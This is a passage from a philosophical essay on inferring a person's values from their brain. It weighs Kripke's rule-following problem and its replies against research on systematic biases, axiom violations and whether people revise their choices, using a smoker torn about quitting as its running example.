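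But this depends on which of the smoker's desires is a higher-order standard. Perhaps the wish to quit is an ordinary desire for approval that the smoker picked up from their family. Their real standard for choosing what to value may be to trust whatever they enjoy, and by that standard the wish to quit should give way. An interpreter would have to look at how the smoker makes other decisions, for example whether they usually trust their pleasures when they think carefully about how to live. Such evidence could often settle the question. If the smoker is confused about this too, the answer would again depend on the weights.

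A single purchase at a party, two months after the smoker quit, is an easier case. An ambitious program would look for an explanation in the wine or the people there. If no explanation shortened the description, the program could treat the purchase as noise, with little effect on the values it attributed to the smoker.

### Distortion or taste

When Ku published the summary, a reader asked how the program could tell a distortion from a rational value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". The reader added that distortions are much of what makes people unique, so removing the distortions might leave everyone nearly the same.

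Ku answered that a distortion is any change in someone's values that doesn't come from satisfying their own higher-order standards. She gave noise, biases and associations only as examples of what she expected the definition to cover. The program has to simulate a person in some circumstances, and those circumstances may affect the person in ways unrelated to their standards. She meant the definition only to discount these effects, not to serve as a general test of irrationality.

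Suppose someone loves strong cheese because their grandmother used to serve it. On Ku's account, this love is not a distortion merely because it began as an association. It is one of the person's present values, and it survives unless their own standards count against it. But if a simulated continuation of the person happened to spend a week in a dairy and became obsessed with cheese, that change would be a distortion. Similarly, the smoker's craving may have begun with the effects of nicotine, but the program treats it as a present desire to be judged by the smoker's standards. A new addiction acquired during the simulation would be a distortion.

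Ku thought that people share many of these standards because of their common evolutionary history, but that their development and surroundings produce subtle differences. Even a shared standard could keep people distinct if it took each person's present state into account. She suspected that people's standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which someone adjusts their particular judgments and general principles until the two are consistent, but the program doesn't assume this.

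This is a clear reply to the charge that Ku treats every quirk as a bias, but it is less clear what happens when the standards themselves seem mistaken. Ku says that we can judge one higher-order standard only by another, or by itself if it applies to itself. A standard that loses is more like an outweighed reason than a distortion. Another reader worried about people whose place in society makes them want to protect their moral views from further thought. Ku replied that such pressures are biases, and that her theory follows only correct reasoning from a person's basic norms. But if the refusal to reconsider is itself one of those norms, and none of the person's other norms count against it, Ku's theory seems to have to respect it, and Richard's problem about the person who is stubbornly wrong returns.

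### Better for whom?

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Ku discussed the project, doubted that brains contain preferences to find, and suggested that preferences belong to our models of people, as parts of a story we tell to make sense of them. A demon that knew every physical fact about your brain and could calculate anything could predict which button you would press from the laws of physics alone, without mentioning what you want. Ku had said that we should attribute thoughts about the outside world to a brain when this gives a better explanation of its workings. The commenter agreed, but asked "better explanation for whom?", since the demon would have no use for such explanations. The commenter would want to tell the demon, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality."

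Ku had already said in the same discussion that she believes preferences are real. In her view, a physical state is a desire if it plays the right role in the brain, just as a piece of metal is a key if it opens a lock. The demon might not need to mention keys, but that wouldn't make them less real. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks only particles exist. It doesn't fully answer the question about explanations, because Ku uses the quality of an explanation to decide which role a state plays. If observers with different aims or abilities would rank two explanations differently, we still have to say whose ranking counts.

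The commenter also gave the example of a thermostat, which opens or closes a switch when a strip of metal bends. We can't say whether it is trying to warm or cool the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, what someone wants may depend on the world their brain is connected to, as Millikan held. Ku answered that the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states, but a more complex brain can represent things outside itself if it reasons about the causes of those states. The program could then find thoughts about the outside world by examining the brain's own reasoning. A thermostat does no such reasoning, so on this view it would have no goals about the room.

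### Charity as an assumption

A normative assumption is a premise about what counts as correct or rational, and we can't get it by observing the system. The principle of charity seems to be one. We can observe that a brain enters a certain state and that an arm then moves, but not that we should prefer the interpretation on which the movement made sense. A sceptic could propose a principle of perversity, which says we should prefer interpretations on which people defeat their own purposes, and every observation would fit it.

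Lewis would answer that a perverse interpretation is not about beliefs and desires. On his view, a desire just is a state that plays a certain role, which includes leading people to do what they think will satisfy it. Someone who used "desire" for states that generally lead people away from the things supposedly desired would be talking about something else. Ku defended charity in a similar way when discussing consciousness, arguing that we need a compelling reason to interpret someone as saying false things nearly all the time if we can instead interpret them as often speaking the truth.

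This is a good reason to reject the principle of perversity, and with it the planner that always picks the worst option. But the meaning of "desire" requires only that people are rational on the whole. That doesn't settle how much irrationality to accept in exchange for a better fit, or whether the smoker is being rational in the mornings.

Relying on an assumption of this kind would be a defect in a theory that claimed to derive someone's values from the physical facts alone, but it isn't a defect in itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no one can infer what people want without such an assumption, and charity has the advantage that people already use it whenever they try to understand each other. A more serious problem is that charity settles hard cases only when we make it more specific. We could add that people reasonably want to be healthy, and conclude that the smoker wants to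 quit. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different beliefs and desires would each interpret Karla charitably and reach different results. The smoker's doctor and drinking companions would probably disagree too.

Ku tries to avoid imposing anyone else's idea of a good life by letting each person's own standards decide what they should value. This is an attractive way to treat the smoker, but the program can find the smoker's standards only by interpreting the smoker's brain, and it needs weights for its criteria before it can do that. The smoker may have views about those weights, but the program can't identify those views until somebody else has chosen an initial set of weights.

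## Communal and irreducible norms

Ku's program needs weights from outside the smoker's brain, as some philosophers would expect. They hold that even a complete description of a person's brain is not enough to distinguish the rule the person follows from the mistakes they make in following it, so we have to add something else. Kripke's Wittgenstein adds the agreement of other people. Other philosophers add a norm that they decline to explain in more basic terms.

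### The grocer and the customer

In his "sceptical solution", Kripke asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what use it is to them, instead of asking what would make it true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a customer who gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numbers up to five and hands over an apple at each one. The two can then say they both mean five by "five", because their responses fit together. If one began giving bizarre answers, the other would gradually lose the right to say this.

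Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, writes that to say Jones means addition is, roughly, to admit him to the group of people whose sums others can depend on. Someone who has lived alone on an island since birth belongs to no such group. Whatever answer seems right to them is right as far as anyone can tell, so Kripke thinks we can't say that this person, considered in isolation, follows or breaks a rule.

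Among other people, by contrast, someone can feel sure of 115 and still be wrong. A person who always drops the carry will still agree with the rest of us whenever nothing carries. If that is enough agreement to count them as an adder, 115 is an error, even though they would say it every time and never take it back. A teacher would probably count them as an adder who needs help, but a shopkeeper hiring a cashier might not. Kripke can accept that the line is vague, because on his account there is no hidden fact about the person that either the teacher or the shopkeeper has missed.

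### A town that never carries

If everyone in a town drops the carry, 115 seems right to all of them and nobody can correct it. Simon Blackburn objected that a community is therefore no better off than the islander, since whatever seems right to it is right. He also thought that the islander could do some checking alone, by comparing today's use of a mark with yesterday's. And a community's dispositions are finite, just as one person's are, so they can't rule out functions that differ from addition only for enormous numbers.

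Kripke has a partial defence. He treats our agreement as a brute fact and says only what it entitles us to assert. He does not claim that agreement makes an answer right, which would turn his solution into a dispositional theory about a community instead of an individual. We may call the town's answer wrong by our own standards, and the townspeople may come to agree when they keep counting a different number of pebbles from the one their written sums give. But this doesn't help with a mistake that everybody makes and nothing exposes, because on Kripke's account nobody would ever be entitled to call it a mistake.

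On Paul Horwich's theory, a word means for each speaker whatever it means in their community, and that depends on how the community's members are disposed to use it. This helps explain the mistake of someone who calls both elms and beeches "elms", if they are willing to defer to people who can tell the trees apart. But Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, points out that the experts can't defer to anyone, and that they too will die before they finish the longest sums. He thinks the brain's internal states don't help either, beyond their role in producing a person's dispositions.

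Wright had a more general objection to the sceptical solution. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and how the world is. If there is no fact about what "snow is white" means, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether it is true. The same would apply to every other sentence, including those in which Kripke explains when a community may say that somebody means addition. A sceptic could also ask what fact determined that people yesterday attached those conditions, rather than others, to "Jones means addition". Wright concluded that anyone who accepts the sceptical argument has no way to confine it to facts about meaning.

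### Stopping at bedrock

John McDowell thinks Kripke should never have accepted the sceptical argument, because it depends on the idea that understanding a word means putting an interpretation on it. Any interpretation can be reinterpreted, so if we accept that idea, we can't answer the sceptic. But a walker who turns left at a signpost doesn't usually interpret it. She was brought up in the custom of going by signposts, and acts on that training. It is a fact that she is following the sign, but we can state it only in words that already distinguish going the right way from going wrong. McDowell borrows Wittgenstein's word "bedrock" for facts of this kind, and thinks it is a mistake to look beneath them for behaviour and feelings.

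McDowell can therefore say that a pupil brought up in the custom of adding makes a mistake when she answers 115, without reducing that mistake to anything else. He does not explain how the pupil learned the custom. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* describes the difficulty for anyone who takes meaning as basic. A small child has no concepts and later has many, but if we describe the stages in between, we risk explaining the concepts in terms of something simpler after all. There is also a practical difficulty, because McDowell gives us no test for whether a pupil who drops every carry has learned the custom and is misapplying it, or never learned it.

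Wright also thinks we needn't reduce meaning to anything else, and he argues that the sceptic's challenge is unfair. Suppose a sceptic asks how you know that you saw rain yesterday, but won't let you rely on your memory of seeing it. You could mention the damp ground and the newspaper's weather report, but both are compatible with your having seen nothing. We wouldn't conclude that there is no fact about what you saw. You know what you saw by remembering it, not by inferring it from other evidence. Wright thinks you can remember what you meant by "plus" in the same way.

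Kripke found it mysterious that a state of a finite mind could determine what to do in endlessly many cases. Wright answered that ordinary intentions do this all the time. If someone intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on their land, their intention covers trespassers they have never imagined, and they know what they intend without inferring it from their past thoughts.

He admitted that this ordinary notion of intention has its own problems, above all how we can know our intentions so directly. In later work he gave a "judgement-dependent" account. Roughly, what you judge that you intend, when you are in a good position to judge, helps determine what you intend rather than merely reporting it. This explains why your word about your own intentions carries special weight. It would also make 115 an error for someone who always drops the carry but sincerely says that they mean to find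 the total. However, the account relies on judgements that already have a definite content, and a sceptic can ask what the person means by "total". It also has to specify what counts as a good position without defining it as one in which the person gets their own intentions right.

In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) agrees with Wright that appealing to intentions adequately answers Kripke's own arguments, but denies that following a rule can always consist in having an intention. Suppose you have a rule of answering every email at once. To act on it, you must recognise that it applies to an email and conclude that you should answer. Drawing that conclusion seems to involve following a rule of reasoning. If following that rule required another intention, you would need a further rule to apply that intention, and so on without end, so you would never answer the email.

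Boghossian thinks that following a rule can't consist in facts about dispositions or neurons either, and that we can't coherently deny that people follow rules. We therefore have to make sense of rule-following but can't, a predicament he compares to Kant's antinomies. One way out is to treat rule-following as basic and stop asking what it consists in. Broome (2012) observed that Boghossian still favoured explaining reasoning as rule-following, but had acquired "some anxiety" about it. Boghossian (2015) concludes that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, it is indeterminate whether we mean addition. Someone who is sure that we mean addition will conclude that natural facts aren't enough to determine meaning.

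Boghossian also distinguishes the rules you follow from those your brain follows, which matters for value extraction. If a malicious scientist rigged your brain to answer every email at once, your brain might be following the rule, but you wouldn't be, because you follow a rule only if it is your reason for acting. (It needn't be a good reason. A gambler who bets on black after a run of reds is still following a rule, though a bad one.) So even with a complete account of the algorithm in the smoker's brain, we might not know which rules the smoker follows. Perhaps nicotine has affected the smoker's brain as the scientist's rigging affected yours, or perhaps the smoker buys cigarettes for the pleasure of smoking them and would give that as their reason.

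### Why 42 comes after 40

Hannah Ginsborg looks for a position between McDowell's and the dispositional one. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011), she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos from listening to other people. The child says "42" after "40", and we ask whether it shouldn't have been 43. The child may not know that each number is two more than the last, and so be unable to cite a rule, but will still insist that 42 comes next. The child takes 42 to be appropriate to the numbers before it without basing this on any rule, and Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness "primitive normativity".

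A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees green things, perhaps as reliably as a child. Ginsborg thinks the same kind of natural disposition explains what both of them say, but the child also takes the response to be appropriate. On her account, you mean addition by "plus" if you are disposed to give the sum and to take it as the appropriate answer in light of your earlier ones. If you forget to carry and say that 68 + 57 is 115, you make a mistake because you fail to do what you were disposed to regard as appropriate. A lump of salt that fails to dissolve makes no mistake, because it doesn't regard anything as appropriate.

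This explains how a slip can be more than an unusual event, but it helps less with regular errors. Someone who always drops the carry is disposed to say 115 and to find it appropriate, so by Ginsborg's definition they mean the no-carry function. She sets this problem aside in the paper, assuming that dispositionalists can deal with the disposition to make mistakes in some other way. She does allow that the correct answer, given what someone means, can differ from the appropriate one. Somebody who unknowingly meant quus would be correct, by their own meaning, to answer 5 to 68 plus 57, but 125 would still be the appropriate way to go on from their earlier small sums. She might say the same of a pupil who meets a carry for the first time. It would be harder to say of a person who has been answering 53 to 29 plus 34 for years, because 115 fits their own past answers better.

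There could also be a child to whom 43 seems just as appropriate as 42 seems to us. Ginsborg denies that this child and one who says 42 are on a par. She thinks our conviction that 42 comes next outweighs the theoretical thought that the other child could say the same about 43, even though we have no neutral argument for it. She also accepts that taking something to be appropriate is a thought with content, and she leaves that one attitude unexplained. Haddock's *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'* (2011) critically examines her claim that this avoids the sceptic's regress. In *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, Alexander Miller sees no reason to prefer her view to one like McDowell's. If both views must take something as basic, hers has the advantage of taking less as basic and connecting it to what people actually do.

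### Correct without "ought"

Defenders of all these views try to account for a norm in meaning. Several philosophers deny that meaning involves one, including Anandi Hattiangadi in her book *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), and Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). They accept that words have conditions of correct use. "Green" is true only of green things, so somebody who calls a blue car green has said something false. But it doesn't follow that the speaker ought to have said something else, since they may be lying to protect the driver from a murderer. An "ought" follows only if we add a principle, such as that people should not lie, and no such principle is part of what "green" means.

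Ginsborg agrees that nobody is obliged to assert a sentence just because it is true. She keeps a weaker sense of "ought", in which saying how you ought to use a word means only saying which uses are correct. Because this sense is so weak, the two sides may not disagree much.

If these critics are right, Kripke's complaint that dispositions show only what a person *will* say loses much of its force. Boghossian sets it aside for this reason, and also because meaning something could consist in having a disposition even if the concept of meaning were normative. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in its producing the most happiness without thinking that "good" and "produces the most happiness" are synonyms.

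The objection from error still stands, because it never depended on a claim about how people ought to use words. Boghossian explains that to make a mistake, in the relevant sense, is only to apply a word to something it isn't true of. But 115 is a mistake in this sense only if "plus" stands for addition and not for the no-carry function, and something has to determine which of them it stands for. Kripke's critics have shown that an account of what determines this needn't include a claim about how people should talk, but they still have to give such an account.

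Desires work in much the same way. If the smoker wants to quit, quitting would satisfy that desire, whether or not the smoker ought to quit. An observer could list the smoker's desires without making any claim about how people should live, but would still have to decide whether the list includes quitting and whether the morning purchases go against it.

### Other people's verdicts and one's own

On any of these views, an observer who wanted to read a person's values from their brain would need a further input. If Kripke's Wittgenstein is right, that input is the practice of a community. We may say that the smoker values health if they talk and behave enough like people we already describe that way. But the smoker might move from a town where nearly everyone smokes to one where hardly anyone does. Their brain may be the same the day after the move as the day before, yet the neighbours in the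 first town see an ordinary pleasure and find the talk of quitting a little odd, while those in the second see a person who can't do what they want.

Moral dissenters are in a worse position. Imagine a society in which nearly everyone thinks slavery is acceptable, and one person says it is wrong. This person agrees with the neighbours about theft, lying and cruelty to children, so the neighbours are entitled to say that they all mean the same thing by "wrong". But then the verdict on slavery is out of line, as 115 is, and the neighbours may correct it as a teacher would. If the person also disagreed about enough other things, the neighbours might decide that the dissenter means something else by "wrong", and that there is no real disagreement. Both descriptions miss that the dissenter is using "wrong" in the sense they all share, and telling the neighbours that they are mistaken about slavery.

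A defender could reply that a community's practice includes more than its present verdicts, since people also give reasons, notice inconsistencies and change their minds. The dissenter can point out that the neighbours would be outraged if anyone treated their own children like this, and the majority may be wrong by the standards of the wider practice. This reply is a real improvement, but it amounts to a whole society correcting itself, so Richard's worry that the result may depend on the order of the corrections applies here too.

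This reply doesn't address a difficulty for value extraction. Even if the dissenter were wrong about slavery, they would still want it abolished. An observer who used agreement to separate values from lapses would treat this conviction as a malfunction and attribute the majority's opinion to the dissenter, so anyone who acted on the extracted values would be serving the majority instead of the dissenter.

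The observer might instead rely on a sense of what is appropriate. In a research plan for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, Ginsborg said she wanted to explore how primitive normativity relates to ethics. Her 2011 paper already compares our confidence in 42 with our commitment to giving every human being equal consideration, which Bernard Williams thought survives the discovery that no neutral argument excludes rival outlooks. That may reassure people who share the commitment. But the slave-owning majority could have said the same of their own outlook, and an observer who belonged to that majority would have used that outlook to interpret the dissenter's brain.

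Wright's account protects the dissenter, because it gives special weight to a person's own judgement of what they intend. If we extend it from intentions to values, the smoker's sincere statement that they want to quit gets the same weight. But the smoker may say on Sunday evening that they want to quit, and on Monday morning, just as sincerely, that they would rather smoke. To say which judgement is better, we have to decide whether a craving makes it harder or easier for a person to know what they want.

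## Whether systematic biases are errors or part of a person's values

The smoker who wants to quit every Sunday evening and to smoke every Monday morning is following a regular pattern, not making an occasional slip. Most replies to Kripke can deal with slips, but they differ on regular patterns, and psychologists have found many of these in people's choices. For example, someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but also prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. After 30 days, the second choice will be between today and tomorrow, and they will want the £100. This impatience could be a mistake in pursuing what they want or part of what they want.

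The wording of a choice also systematically affects what people choose. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They told some people that, of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years. They gave others the same facts as numbers of deaths, such as 10 during surgery and 32 by the end of the first year. Only 18% of those told about survivors chose radiation, compared with 44% of those told about deaths.

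Each person heard only one description, so we can't tell who would have switched. But suppose the smoker falls ill and would choose surgery if told how many patients survive, but radiation if told how many die. An observer who wants to know which treatment the smoker prefers must decide how to interpret these choices.

### Cohen and Stein on human rationality

In the 1970s, many psychologists concluded from such experiments that people reason badly. L. J. Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show that people's competence in reasoning is irrational.

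To call an answer a fallacy, a psychologist needs a standard of good reasoning. Cohen thought that neither natural science nor mathematics could supply one, since a proof within a system of logic doesn't show that the system is the right one to use. He thought we accept a principle of reasoning because it fits our intuitions about particular inferences, once we have organised those intuitions into a consistent system. A theory of people's competence has to account for the same intuitions, much as a grammar has to account for speakers' judgments about sentences. If both come from the same intuitions, people's competence can't fall short of the standard.

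Cohen accepted that people give wrong answers in experiments. He attributed some of these to cognitive illusions, which are failures of performance, and others to ignorance of mathematics or science. In the remaining cases, he thought the psychologists were wrong, because they had chosen an unsuitable standard or misapplied a suitable one.

One of his examples shows how much this can excuse. You have either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. They are equally deadly without treatment, and you can't safely have both treatments. A test that is right 80% of the time for each disease indicates that you have B. Of 1,000 patients like you, 950 have A and 50 have B, so the test will indicate B for 190 patients with A and 40 patients with B. Only 40 of those 230 results, or 17%, are right. Cohen thought you should still choose the treatment for B, because you should care about how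 reliably the test works in your own case, not about how common the diseases are. But if all 230 patients followed this advice, 190 would get the wrong treatment.

Cohen's argument also seems to protect fallacies that survive careful thought. Suppose a gambler thinks hard about roulette and still feels sure that red is due after five blacks. Cohen could reply that the gambler has other intuitions that conflict with this one, for example that a wheel can't remember where the ball landed. The conflict may make the gambler reconsider, but it isn't guaranteed to.

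Edward Stein's *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) discusses the most sophisticated version of the argument, in which reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments, determines both how people ought to reason and what their competence is. Stein replied that these involve two different processes. When we decide how people ought to reason, we can draw on mathematics, science and philosophy as well as intuition. A theory of competence describes what is in ordinary people's heads, which needn't include that knowledge. Mathematicians took centuries to develop the theory of probability, and we have no reason to expect everybody already had it.

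*Without Good Reason* (Stein 1996) concluded that whether human beings are rational is an empirical question, which we need an advanced science of the mind to answer. This seems right, and a comparison with grammar helps to explain why. It makes little sense to suppose that all English speakers have always been wrong about how to form English plurals, because English is the language they speak. But everyone could be wrong about the chance that a medical test result is correct, and we could find out by counting how many patients got a correct result.

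In a review of the book, the philosopher J. D. Kenyon worried that Stein might be too quick to treat regular errors as evidence of an irrational competence. People might instead be generally rational but prone to err in particular circumstances. Kenyon thought this would always be the simpler explanation, because the norms of good reasoning are simpler than the patterns of error. But a short description of a person can include a regular error, as with the no-carry rule.

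Stein's view allows a bias to be irrational without being a malfunction, just as a faulty adder's brain can perfectly follow a procedure that omits carrying. An observer could then learn the smoker's whole competence and still need a separate standard to judge it. We have such standards for probability, but it is less obvious what standard would apply to the smoker's wish to smoke.

### Welfare without consistent choices

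Economists have a similar dispute about preferences. They traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences, which we can infer from their choices, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. If the smoker's choice depends on the wording, inferring preferences from choices gives two incompatible answers about what the smoker prefers.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, proposed using only the consistent part of people's choices. On their definition, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if they never choose *y* when *x* is available. The smoker doesn't unambiguously choose either surgery or radiation over the other. But if they would never choose some third treatment when surgery is available, we can say that surgery is better for them than that treatment. This approach never overrules a choice, but it leaves open whether surgery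 or radiation is better for the smoker, which is the comparison they most need.

To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel allowed economists to set aside choices made under unsuitable conditions. They imagined a person who chooses one option after hearing a description of it, but a different option when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the person was sitting in the dark, or a brain scan shows that they had trouble processing what they saw, we should rely on the choice they made after hearing everything. Either finding is evidence that the person didn't take in some of the written information.

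In an earlier paper from 2004, Bernheim and Rangel applied similar reasoning to addiction, arguing that addictive drugs interfere with the brain's mechanism for predicting how much pleasure something will bring. On this account, the sight of a lighter can make the smoker expect far more pleasure than the cigarette will provide. We could identify this error without deciding what the smoker ought to want, because the prediction differs from what the smoker later feels. This is probably the best case for treating a craving as a mistake. But it still assumes that the smoker smokes for pleasure, and it doesn't apply to a smoker who knows how little they will enjoy the cigarette and wants it anyway. It also doesn't help with the choice of treatment, since the smoker may fully understand both descriptions.

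Other economists have gone further and tried to work out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) objected that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Recovering the agent's preferences would mean removing the shell's effects. But psychologists have explained many biases without finding any such agent, and they have no evidence that it would have consistent preferences if it existed.

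Infante and colleagues illustrated this with a "SuperReasoner", who has ordinary human feelings but perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning. In a cafeteria, this person might want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They could know about this effect and still feel it. Better reasoning wouldn't remove it, because wanting something more when it is closer isn't a fallacy.

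That seems convincing for cake. The cancer case is different because the two descriptions of treatment report the same facts. A patient who noticed this might well be troubled at having chosen differently depending on the description, but being troubled doesn't tell the patient whether to choose surgery or radiation.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the criticism, and *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) replied that his own response also implicitly relied on an inner rational agent. (An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offered a way to do without this inner agent. He distinguished procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. We could use structural rationality to correct someone's preferences without claiming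 that any part of them already has the corrected ones. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but coherence alone often permits several corrections. For example, the smoker would be equally coherent whether they always chose surgery or always chose radiation.

### Savage changes his mind

Instead of deciding for people which of their choices are mistakes, we could ask them. The best-known case is that of Leonard Savage, who worked out a set of axioms for rational choice. In Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais gave him some imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. In the version that Savage later used to explain his reaction, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

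| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, but choose D over C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage's sure-thing principle requires us to ignore them, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. When Savage looked at the gambles this way, he decided that he had made an error and changed his answer. Allais thought that the original choices were not a mistake.

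In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would agree with Savage. They gave 29 people choices like these, with imaginary money, and then showed each person an argument against their choices. When people chose again, the most common response was still to break the principle.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück published a larger version of this test in 2024, with 147 people who could win real money. Of the 60 people who initially broke the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. But after reading Allais's argument, 31 of the 87 who had initially obeyed it switched to the pattern he defended. The share of people who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after the arguments. At first, they broke it in both directions about equally often, but afterwards 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 did the opposite, which nobody had defended.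 So people seem to have given up choices for which they could see no good reason, but they didn't agree on what counts as a good reason.

### Choosing a rule before a gamble

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any gambles. Participants saw diagrams of six standard axioms, including one that says your choice shouldn't change when an option you didn't choose is removed. For each axiom, they could have the rule applied to a choice or make the choice themselves, knowing that their payment might depend on this decision. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included an opposite for each axiom, to find out how many people would accept any rule they saw.

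On average, about 85% of participants accepted each standard axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite. Participants then chose between gambles that had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

For example, one problem had people choose among a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Some people chose the $10 gamble from all three, but the $6 gamble when the $7 gamble was removed. If they had accepted the rule against this, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule and both choices on one screen. They could then change a choice, give up the rule, do both or change nothing.

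| What people did about a conflict | Standard axioms (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by people's own standards, though they warned against generalising too far. The results varied widely between axioms. People changed their gambles in 78% of conflicts with the rule about unavailable options, but in only 34% of conflicts with the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's principle. In a further online experiment with 500 people, participants were no more likely to change their gambles to fit independence than to fit its opposite (31% in both cases).

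*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data. The original analysis had given more weight to people who broke many rules and to axioms that the experiment tested more often. After correcting for this as far as possible, the reanalysis found that people favoured only two of the six axioms over their opposites. These were the axiom about unavailable options and transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. For one other axiom, so few people had accepted the opposite that the comparison had little chance of showing a difference.

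They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about unavailable options. People who had accepted the rule and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The original effect appeared again, but it was much smaller, and most violations remained. As many as 51% of participants accepted the opposite rule, compared with 78% for the standard one. Many of them may not have understood what they were accepting.

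### What people's corrections can tell us

These experiments come close to directly testing the view that an error is an answer you would take back. When someone accepts a rule, sees that one of their choices broke it and changes that choice, we have some reason to call the original choice a mistake, and we don't have to decide for them that the rule is good.

But people can also change an answer just because someone asks them to reconsider it. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't ask participants to reconsider choices that already fitted a rule, since they expected too many questions to tire people out, so we don't know how often people would have changed those choices too. The opposite rules provide a partial comparison, and 20% changed their gambles to fit one, which suggests that some people will revise their choices to fit almost any rule.

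People may also feel pressure to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck thought this pressure would be weaker if a participant's decisions conflicted with each other rather than with an expert's view. That is a sensible precaution, but people may also dislike contradicting themselves. Everyone in the laboratory experiment considered the rules before the gambles. Someone who saw a tempting gamble first might have rejected the rule that forbids it, leaving nothing to correct. In the Osnabrück experiment, people chose first and read an argument afterwards, and many found the argument for breaking the principle persuasive. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both methods as involving a kind of "education" or "preaching".

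It isn't clear that the people who revised their gambles understood the axiom better, either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of cases and gave up the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If revising the gambles reflected a better grasp of the axiom, we might have expected high scorers to favour it more than low scorers did, though Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that this is only a correlation.

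A refusal to revise is just as ambiguous. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who keep violating the independence axiom may reject it as a norm, or may find it too complicated to recognise that they are violating it. Their choices may express their values in the first case, but may be mistakes in the second.

Even if a person clearly wants to be consistent, we may not be able to tell which of their choices was the mistake. The person who chose the $10 gamble from three options and the $6 gamble from two can satisfy the rule by changing either choice. The smoker might agree that the description of a treatment shouldn't matter, look at both descriptions together and settle on surgery. This would be good evidence that they want surgery now, but not that they had preferred it all along, especially if they would have settled on radiation after reading the descriptions in the other order.

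### Biases that save effort

A standard that ignores the cost of thinking may be unfair to people. In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out an approach called resource-rational analysis, which compares people with the best that a mind could do with its limited time and computing power. For a given kind of problem, it identifies

> the algorithm, among those the brain could run, that maximises the expected value of its results minus the cost of running it

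Lieder and Griffiths recommend starting with the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The theorist makes assumptions about which algorithms the brain could use and how much time and computation each would take, works out which is best, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, the theorist revises the assumptions and tries again.

The approach can explain a systematic error. People who estimate a number often start from a first guess and don't move far enough away from it. Suppose the first guess is 64 units too low, and each step of thinking halves the error but takes effort as bad as being 5 units out. Error and effort together add up to 64 with no steps, 37 after one, 26 after two, 23 after three and 24 after four. The best choice is therefore to stop after three steps, with an estimate that is still 8 units too low. A person who uses this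 method will err in the direction of their first guess every time, and would be worse off if they thought for longer.

If this explanation is right, people should move further from their first guess when accuracy matters more, and less far when the penalty for taking time is higher. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues reported both effects in two experiments that varied the penalties for time and error separately. This is similar to giving a person paper to see whether limited memory explains their mistakes. An error that shrinks when accuracy is better rewarded looks more like a result of saving effort than a preference for low numbers.

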